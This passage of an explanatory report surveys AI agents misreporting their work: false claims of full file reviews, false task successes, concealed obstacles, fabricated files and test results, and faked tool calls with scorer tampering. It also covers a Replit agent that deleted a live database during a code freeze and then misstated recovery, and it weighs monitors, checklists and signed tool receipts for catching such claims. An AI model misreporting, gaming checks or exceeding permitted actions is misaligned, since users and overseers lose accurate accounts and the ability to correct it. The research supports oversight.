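A user who reads "I reviewed every file" needs to know how often such claims are true. Opus 5 made 36 false claims of this kind. Even if it also claimed a full review in all 39 runs where it touched every file, only 39 of its 75 claims, or 52%, would be true. The same calculation for all 12 models gives at most 366 true claims out of 775, or 47%.

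These false claims also hid poor work. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. The main reason is that agents rarely report a defect without reading all the relevant lines. They reported 83% of defects when they had read those lines and 2% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap did worst, missing 77%, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

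### How far the figures apply

A file counts as touched even if the agent covered only some of its distinctive lines, so some incomplete work goes undetected. Only 19.3% of runs covered every distinctive line. In one proof review, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 files but covered only 57% of their distinctive lines. Its statement that it had read all 240 did not count as an overclaim.

The AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, only classified the 774 incomplete reviews. Other software had already identified which files the agent had touched and given the judge the list. When Smyth and colleagues collected eight verdicts on each review, all eight agreed for 91% of the reviews. Most disagreements were about whether a misleading report was an omission or an overclaim, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. The judge is therefore consistent, although it could repeat the same mistake in all eight verdicts.

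The choice of tasks limits the results. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler tasks. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The percentages apply to long, tedious reviews, and a user who asks an agent to check three files has less reason to worry.

Similar cases occur in ordinary use. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports one described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. It reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11.

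Dividing up the reading is one possible remedy. In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade subagents, helper agents that each take on part of a job. The counts of misleading reports below are calculated from their percentages.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports | 276 | 183 |
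| Misleading share of all runs | 46% | 30.5% |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 81% | 94% |

Smyth and colleagues emphasise the last row and conclude that subagents do not make reports more honest. But with subagents, a user would receive about a third fewer misleading reports, because more of the reviews would be complete. She would lose the occasional warning, because an agent that uses subagents and still leaves files unread almost never discloses this in its report.

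### When someone else can check

Reading a file doesn't change it, so nobody else is likely to notice when an agent falsely claims to have read one. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used published runs from a test called tau2-bench to study claims that other people could in principle check. Agents in this test serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. One agent wrote that it had refunded $686 to a customer's card, but the database had no record of the refund.

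Of the 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those the agent claimed success in its last message. These "false successes" made up 6% of all runs and 36% of failures. They accounted for 45% of failures in the airline setting, 48% in the shop setting and only 3% in the phone company setting.

At the airline and the shop, only the agent could change records. At the phone company, the simulated customer could also act on the system and check its state. This may keep false claims from lasting to the end of a conversation, because a customer who can see that her phone still has no signal will tell the agent, which then has to fix the problem or give up.

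Advani presents this as a hypothesis because only one of the three settings worked this way, and that setting produced only 15 false successes. Phone problems may also lead agents to transfer customers to a person more often, and Advani counts a transfer as an honest failure.

Advani then tested whether another AI could catch false successes, since many companies monitor agents by having a language model read their records. Each model was scored by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and none of the five models scored above 0.65, whatever instructions they received. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work, as a trusting user might.

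A much simpler program, trained on word patterns in runs with known outcomes, did better than the best AI judge. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs the program rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the judge's ratings. About half of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms. The judge in OverclaimBench had an easier task because it was told which files the agent had touched.

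Making agents report in a fixed format does not solve the problem either, because a status that the agent fills in is still only a claim. In AppWorld, another test that Advani analysed, agents finish a task by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. The analysis covered two agent designs that sometimes used "fail". Among their failed runs with a recorded status, 75.8% were marked "success". The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, so the rate may have changed.

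### Tasks that something has blocked

Agents also face tasks they cannot finish as requested. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 200 tasks that each contained an obstacle and checked whether the models' reports mentioned it.

| Obstacle | Reports that did not disclose it | Runs in which the agent made a fake file |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% | |
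| The file lacked the necessary information | 76.4% | |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similar one | 53.6% | |
| The agent had no download tool | 72.1% | 22.3% |
| The requested document did not exist online | 60.7% | 45.0% |

An agent that cannot find a report on the web might make one up, save it under the requested name and then analyse it. This is harder for a user to catch than if the agent only claimed to have downloaded the report, because she will find a file when she checks the folder.

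The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their results varied. GPT-5 never fabricated the non-existent document, but it failed to disclose a missing download tool 72.5% of the time. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models in 477 situations that put them under pressure, and also found that agents claimed to have finished after an action had failed. Deceptive reports were most common when an instruction came from an authority or when tools or files were corrupted.

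Guo and colleagues found that explicit instructions to be honest reduced undisclosed failures, from 63.8% to 25.0% for one DeepSeek model. Giving an agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure also helped in some cases. Undisclosed failures fell from 92.5% to 25.0% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

### Error, training and deception

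An agent may give a false report because it made a mistake, because its training rewarded appearing to succeed, or because it is trying to deceive someone. The user ends up with the same false belief in each case, which is a good reason to define overclaiming without reference to intent. But developers need to know the cause to fix the problem.

Some false reports look like mistakes. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, it sometimes approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form. The model also wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest it may have reconstructed a familiar proof instead of checking the one in the file, though they have not established this. An agent may also repeat a subagent's false claim without verifying it.

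Training could make false claims more common. Developers improve models partly by having people or software grade their work and then reinforcing whatever scores well. Suppose a grader gives an honest report of a partial review a score of *r*, and a claim of a full review a score of 1. If the grader catches a false claim, which happens with probability *q*, the claim scores zero. On average, a false claim scores higher than an honest report when

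1 − *q* > *r*.

In a hypothetical example, an honest report of unfinished work scores 0.6, while a false claim of success scores 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches it. Training then favours the false claim unless the grader catches more than 40% of such claims. A grader who sees only the final report will probably catch far fewer. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts which merely looked successful.

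The problem could also arise without bad grading. If every training task is easy enough for the model to finish, its claims of completion are always true, so it never gets feedback that distinguishes finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. The difference appears only when a user assigns a long, tedious task. Smyth and colleagues offer both explanations but did not test either.

Showing that an agent intended to deceive takes stronger evidence than showing that its report was false. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour they studied "upward deception", comparing the agent to an employee who hides a failure from a superior. The logs in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* contain notes such as "No results found!" followed by a confident answer. The failure was therefore visible in the record, but the agent may not have been trying to mislead the user, since a model trained to produce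 complete-looking answers might do the same without that aim. The evidence of intent would be stronger if agents made false claims mainly when they had reason to believe that nobody could check those claims.

Better evidence of deception comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and agents that expected the test's scorer to inspect their records had experimented with tampering. Their target was a scorer rather than an ordinary user, but the incident matters for anyone who checks an agent's claims against its trace, because the trace is good evidence only if the agent cannot alter it.

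### What developers ask for and measure

Developers treat false claims of completion as a fault. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on such claims in their system cards, the documents a developer publishes about its tests of a new model. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. OpenAI had already acknowledged in 2025, Nolan reports, that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist.

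To discourage o3 from claiming work it had not done, OpenAI trained it on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were nevertheless misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The test did not include a version of GPT-5.6 without this training, so it does not show whether the training helped. A model may also learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped partway through a possible one.

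Rates of false claims are easy to misread because they depend on which runs the developer counts. When Smyth and colleagues required Opus 5 to use subagents, it left files untouched in only six of 100 runs, but it falsely claimed a full review in five of those six. The rate of false claims was therefore 5% of all runs, or 83% of the runs with untouched files. The first rate is more useful for deciding how much to worry about the next report, while the second better measures whether the model discloses a gap when there is one. Six cases are too few to estimate the second rate precisely.

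### What users notice

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026 to find out what goes wrong in everyday use. An AI classifier found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. Users described 6,623 separate failures in these posts. In 679 of the failures (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions, which was the fourth most common of 23 kinds of failure. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise.

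The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents misreport their work. Reddit users may differ from other users, the communities leaned towards coding, and people are more likely to post about failures that annoy them. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures in a sample the researchers checked by hand, and people can complain only about the false reports they discover.

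Smyth and colleagues cite another analysis, of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. The two studies used different categories, so comparing 10% with 23% does not show how many false reports users overlook.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, most of them software engineers or researchers. Each read short scenarios about five kinds of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). They rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice.

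Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and they judged written scenarios instead of trying to catch real failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But people who had missed such a failure would have said they had never experienced it, so the experienced group would tend to contain those who found it noticeable.

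After an agent misreported an action, participants often planned to check its work by hand. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its instructions, now reads the diff, a line-by-line list of changes to the files, instead of trusting the agent's summary. This is a good habit for work that changes files, but it would not have caught the false claims in OverclaimBench. Those claims were about reading files, which leaves no changes for a diff to show.

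### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" after getting empty results. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, so its account of what it did was largely correct. Its account of why is much less trustworthy, because it wrote this afterwards in reply to an angry user, and "panicked" is the sort of word people use in an apology.

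The agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that it had told him he could not roll the project back to an earlier saved state because it had destroyed every version of the database. He later found that the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described rollbacks as reversing database changes.

Unlike most false reports, which make an agent's work look better than it was, this one made the damage look worse. It could have done just as much harm, because a user who believes her data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand or make changes that complicate a rollback. Lemkin could have checked the documentation, but he seems to have taken the agent's word at first. He told Fortune that he would have challenged it if he had known then what he had since learned.

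Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback system. The company was also working on a mode only for planning and chat, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking their live code. In that mode the agent could only propose changes, even if it said it had made them.

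## Interfaces that separate proposals from completed actions

When an agent can only propose changes, users have little doubt about what it has done, but most people use an agent because they want it to do the work. An agent that acts needs an interface that clearly distinguishes suggestions, pending actions, finished actions and the agent's own reports.

### A research interface for a web agent

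*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source interface that Microsoft Research built to study how people supervise agents. Its agent can browse the web, run code and work with files. The task screen shows the agent's messages on one half and the browser it controls on the other.

Suppose a user asks the agent to order a pizza. The agent first writes a plan in numbered steps, such as finding the restaurant's website and adding the pizza to the cart. She can edit the steps or ask for changes in the chat. The agent may search the web while writing the plan, but it does not start the task until she accepts the plan.

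Once the agent starts, the user can watch it work in the browser. An animation previews each action, and the user can pause the agent or take over the page at any time.

The agent's developers sorted its actions into those that always need the user's approval, such as uploading a file, those that never do, such as scrolling, and those that sometimes do, such as clicking a button. A click's effect depends on the button, so a separate language model judges whether each click needs approval. If that model mistakes a "Place order" button for a harmless one, the agent places the order without asking.

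The interface groups the agent's messages under the steps of the plan. When a step ends, the interface collapses its messages and advances a progress bar. The agent's lead model decides when a step is complete, so the bar also advances if the model wrongly concludes that a pizza is in the cart. At the end, the agent writes a final answer, which the user can check by opening the collapsed steps or asking a follow-up question. The agent may answer that question without looking at the website again.

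| Part of the screen | Action status | Where the status comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Plan editor | Proposed | The software, which waits for her to accept |
| Approval prompt | Pending | The software, which holds the action back |
| Live browser | Done, if the page shows the result | The website |
| Screenshots in the trace | Done, if the page showed the result at that moment | The website |
| Step messages and progress bar | Claimed | The language model |
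| Final answer | Claimed | The language model |

The browser is the best evidence of whether the order went through, but it shows only one page at a time. A user who comes back after half an hour will probably find it quicker to read the final answer.

### Three items in the log, two in the cart

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find this agent's errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants knew about agents but had never used Magentic-UI, and they ran three tasks at the same time. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

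| Task | Attempts | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one pizza order that went wrong, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant read the log and mistook a claimed action for a completed one, although the cart was in the same interface.

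One mistake in nine attempts is too little data to estimate how often this happens. The other eight orders were correct, so we can't tell from them whether those participants looked at the cart or also trusted the log.

Most of the aquarium errors came instead from an assumption the agent made. In six attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. A perfect display of action status would not have helped, because the agent had carried out its search and its calculation.

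The user study in the earlier paper by Mozannar and colleagues seems to draw on the same sessions, since the tasks and several quotations match. The two papers should not count as separate evidence. In the earlier paper, the participant with the wrong cart was one of six who thought the agent did not need approval to add items to a cart. That view is reasonable because a cart is easy to correct. An approval prompt would not have revealed the missing item, since it appears before an action and cannot show whether the action worked.

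Participants also disagreed about how easy it was to return to a task. Some relied on the summaries, while one found it hard to tell what the agent had done after looking away. Magentic-UI puts a red dot on tasks that need the user's input. Most participants who mentioned the dot found it clear, but two found it confusing. Two participants suggested adding a summary of each task's status.

### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

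Because participants had found the full trace long and repetitive, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays in their second study. The 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers to finished research tasks were correct.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short text with links to screenshots. The specification was a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. The counts below come from the published percentages.

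| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly (of 23) | Right answers judged correctly (of 12) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 | 11 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 | 10 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 | 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed sensible, or "quite reasonable", as one wrote. But an agent can follow a sensible process and still fail at one step, such as by opening the right page but reading the wrong price. A flowchart showing "open calendar, move meeting, email guests" would look just as sensible if the email had failed.

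The specification's better result is only suggestive. Each display came with different tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. People also spent longer with the specification and consulted the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They may have caught more errors partly because the checklist left them unsure, so they checked the trace themselves.

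### Faster checking and false confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking its icons took the user to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with a copy of the original display. Half of the answers were wrong.

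The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. Many people would take that tick to mean that the agent's work had been checked.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
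| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual results spread around their average. For two separate sets of results,

*g* = (*M*₂ − *M*₁) ÷ *s* × (1 − 3 ÷ (4*N* − 9)).

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages for the original and new displays, *s* is the standard deviation of the two sets combined, and *N* is the total number of results. The last part of the formula reduces the estimate slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it.

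For the time taken to catch an error, the difference is −41.2 seconds, *s* is 61.7 seconds and *N* is 26:

*g* = −41.2 ÷ 61.7 × (1 − 3 ÷ 95) = −0.65.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels don't indicate how certain an effect is. The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study cannot establish that the two displays were equally good.

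The intervals for time and confidence may still be too narrow, because the researchers calculated them as if every judgement came from a different person, when each participant made several. The time comparison also includes only the cases in which someone caught an error, and the people and tasks in those cases may have differed between displays.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the original display and the same number with the new one. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because people accepted all 24 right answers, compared with 22 with the original. So there is no sign here that the checklist helped anyone catch an additional error, and people who missed one felt surer that the answer was right, which is worrying because someone who feels sure has less reason to look again.

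Participants could also search the web, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Users at home would probably check less. In both later studies, people judged whether an answer was right, so the results do not show how well either display would help someone tell whether an agent had sent a message or booked a room.

### Does helping with the plan improve judgement?

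*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people who edit a plan judge it better than people who only read it. The study had 248 online participants. A simulated assistant, running on the older model GPT-3.5-turbo, planned and carried out six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or setting an alarm. About half of the participants could edit its plans, and about half could approve, correct or replace each action as the assistant worked. Some could do both, and some neither.

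Three of the six original plans had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result, and the researchers counted trusting a flawless plan or distrusting a flawed one as correct. Every group was correct about half the time, whether or not its members could edit. A person who trusted every original plan would have scored exactly half.

Participants who could neither edit plans nor supervise actions trusted, on average, 87% of the flawless plans and 86% of the flawed ones. Some of this trust was reasonable, because a flawed plan could still work; one led to the right result 78% of the time in this group. But 89% of these participants also trusted a currency exchange plan that failed every time.

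In that task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. Participants with editing tools could have fixed this by splitting the step, but only 10% to 13% of their attempts ended correctly. Although the tutorial had explained the one-action rule, the plan looks fine to anyone who doesn't have that rule in mind.

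Editing could also make plans worse. The original plan for the alarm task was flawless, and the assistant got the right result 95% of the time when nobody intervened. When people could edit the plan, this fell to 75%. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered average plan quality.

Supervising the actions helped significantly in only one task, a trip to Japan in which the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%, so most results were still wrong. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, and people planning their own holiday might take more care. But a better model could write more convincing plans, which would make the remaining flaws harder to spot.

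Editing a plan is more useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't. Mozannar and colleagues had a language model simulate a user while their agent, Magentic-UI, answered 162 difficult questions. When the simulated user had a human-written solution, the success rate rose from 30% to 52%. Real users don't have the solution, but they know their own preferences, and many participants in the Magentic-UI study edited plans to include them.

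Cocoa, a system for scientific research, takes joint planning further by letting the user and the agent divide the steps between them. This should make it clearer who has to act next. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting output than on anything else, so joint planning did not remove the need to check. Neither this finding nor the experiment by He and colleagues suggests that helping to plan makes people better at judging the result.

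### Where common displays get their information

Everyday products separate proposals from completed actions in many ways. A status is most reliable when it comes from the system the action affects, such as the calendar or the mail server, and least reliable when it comes from the model's words. The comparison below is inferred from how these features usually work, not from an experiment.

| Display | Where the status comes from | How it can mislead |
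|---|---|---|
| Suggested edits in a document | The document editor | The user reads the page as if the changes were final, while the official text is still the old one |
| Code diff | The saved files, or the agent's proposed changes | The same view can appear before and after the changes reach the disk |
| Draft message | The email program, if the draft is in its drafts folder | In a chat window, the text of a draft can look just like a copy of a sent message |
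| Dry run, which reports what a command would do | The program that would run the command | The output can resemble a real run, and conditions may change before the real one |
| Label such as "Sent" | The affected system, or the model | The label looks the same in both cases |
| Tool receipt, a record of a tool's use | The software that runs the tools | The tool may have worked without achieving what the user wanted |
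| Undo button | The affected system, if it can reverse the action | The user assumes that it reverses everything, including messages people have read |

An undo feature can make it less clear whether an action has been completed. Some email programs offer "undo send" by holding each message for a few seconds, but they display "Message sent" during the delay. This rarely harms a user who is watching the screen, but one who shuts her laptop during those seconds may not know whether the message was sent.

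Code diffs are trickier because the same screen can serve as both a proposal and a record. *Antigravity bug* (2026), a post on a Google developer forum, describes a diff in Google's coding tool Antigravity that listed changes to seven files, two of them new. After the user pressed "Accept all", the agent reported that it had implemented the feature and that the tests had passed, and included the test output. When the user searched the computer, neither new file existed.

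This is one user's unconfirmed account, and it is not entirely consistent. The user first writes that none of the changes reached the disk, but later mentions a file that contained part of one. When challenged, the agent wrote that its changes had been in a temporary copy of the files and that it had invented the test results. Like the Replit agent's apology, this explanation is weak evidence, and it does not account for why the new files were still missing after the user had accepted them.

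If the account is accurate, both the button and the agent's report misled the user. Pressing "Accept all" recorded the user's decision but did not prove that the software had saved anything. The user suggests that the button should list which changes succeeded and which failed. For that list to be trustworthy, the software would need to read the files back from the disk instead of relying on the agent's report.

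### Tool receipts

Diffs show only what an agent changed, so users need other evidence, such as a record of every tool the agent used, to check its claims about what it read or searched. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that creates such records and compares them with the agent's reports.

In Basu's system, the software that runs the tools writes a receipt for each use, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model cannot forge one. The software can warn the user if the model reports five emails from Alice when the receipt records three, or if it cites a search that has no receipt.

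Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented agent responses in four languages. Two thirds contained a deliberate falsehood.

| False statement | Detected |
|---|---|
| The agent used a tool that it never ran | 94.2% |
| Nothing was found, although the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| A guess presented as a fact | 82.3% |
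| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the accurate responses. But the six kinds of falsehood were equally common and their detection rates average 87%, so the overall figure may be slightly too high.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters if most reports are true. If 50 of 1,000 reports were false, the system would flag about 46 of them at Basu's overall rates, along with 38 true reports. Almost half of its warnings would be wrong, and users might start to ignore them.

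The test used planted errors, which may be easier to catch than the ones agents make in practice. Some checks depend on the model labelling its own statements as facts or guesses, which models did only 85% to 92% of the time when instructed to. The check for missing receipts doesn't depend on these labels, so it is the most useful one for telling whether an action was completed.

A genuine receipt still proves only what the tool returned. If a mail server accepts a message and then fails to deliver it an hour later, the receipt is authentic even though the colleague never heard about the meeting. Basu did not test the system with users, so it is unclear whether people would understand a label such as "Fully Verified" or treat it like the green ticks in the checklist study.

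### Moving a meeting, step by step

The user who wants to move her Thursday meeting and tell four colleagues needs to know whether each action has been completed. A display could keep a short list of actions above the chat, with software updating the list from the calendar and the mail server. This design is an inference from the evidence above, and its details would need testing.

| What has just happened | Calendar | Message |
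|---|---|---|
| The agent has made a suggestion | Proposed: Friday at 10. The meeting is still on Thursday. | Proposed: draft for 4 people. Not sent. |
| She has approved the new time | Done: the calendar shows Friday at 10. | Waiting for your approval. Not sent. |
| She has approved the message | Done: the calendar shows Friday at 10. | Sending to 4 people. |
| The mail server has replied | Done: the calendar shows Friday at 10. | Sent to 3 people. Not sent to Maria: address rejected. |
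| She has corrected Maria's address | Done: the calendar shows Friday at 10. | Sent to 4 people. |

The proposal shows both what the agent suggests and what has not changed. If the user closes the window at this point, she has at least had the chance to read that the meeting is still on Thursday. The buttons should name their effects, such as "Move to Friday at 10" and "Email 4 people", because "Accept" could mean only that she likes the suggestion. Some calendars email everyone automatically when a meeting moves. If hers does, the first button has to mention the email, or she will send it without having approved it.

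After she approves the new time, the software changes the entry and then reads it back from the calendar. The list shows "Done" only after this check. If the calendar returns an error, the entry stays on Thursday, and the software should hold back the message so that nobody receives the wrong time.

The message to Maria then fails to deliver. The agent may still write "I've moved the meeting and told everyone", but the list above it shows "Sent to 3 people". The software could also flag the contradiction. It should offer to resend the message only to Maria, because a general "Try again" button might send the other three a second copy.

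If the connection drops before the mail server replies, the email may or may not have been sent, so the display should show its status as "Unknown". Showing "Failed" would encourage the user to send it again. Some online services avoid duplicates by giving each request a unique number and ignoring repeats. If the email service can't do this, the display should suggest checking the sent folder before resending.

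"Sent" should also mean only that the mail server accepted the message, not that the user's colleagues have read it. If a delivery failure arrives an hour later, the interface has to update the list and should notify the user, because she has probably moved on.

If she later changes her mind, the software can move the meeting back to Thursday but cannot unsend the four emails. An undo button should therefore offer to move the meeting and draft a correction, rather than imply that it can restore everything.

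Two approvals may be too many for a weekly catch-up. A single button, "Move the meeting and email 4 people", would cover both actions, and the list could still report the two results separately. Separate results matter because people approve most prompts, often out of habit. A user who clicks without reading can still learn from the list that Maria hasn't been told the meeting has moved.

Researchers could use the action-status test described earlier to compare this display with an ordinary chat window, and include a failed send like Maria's among the actions.
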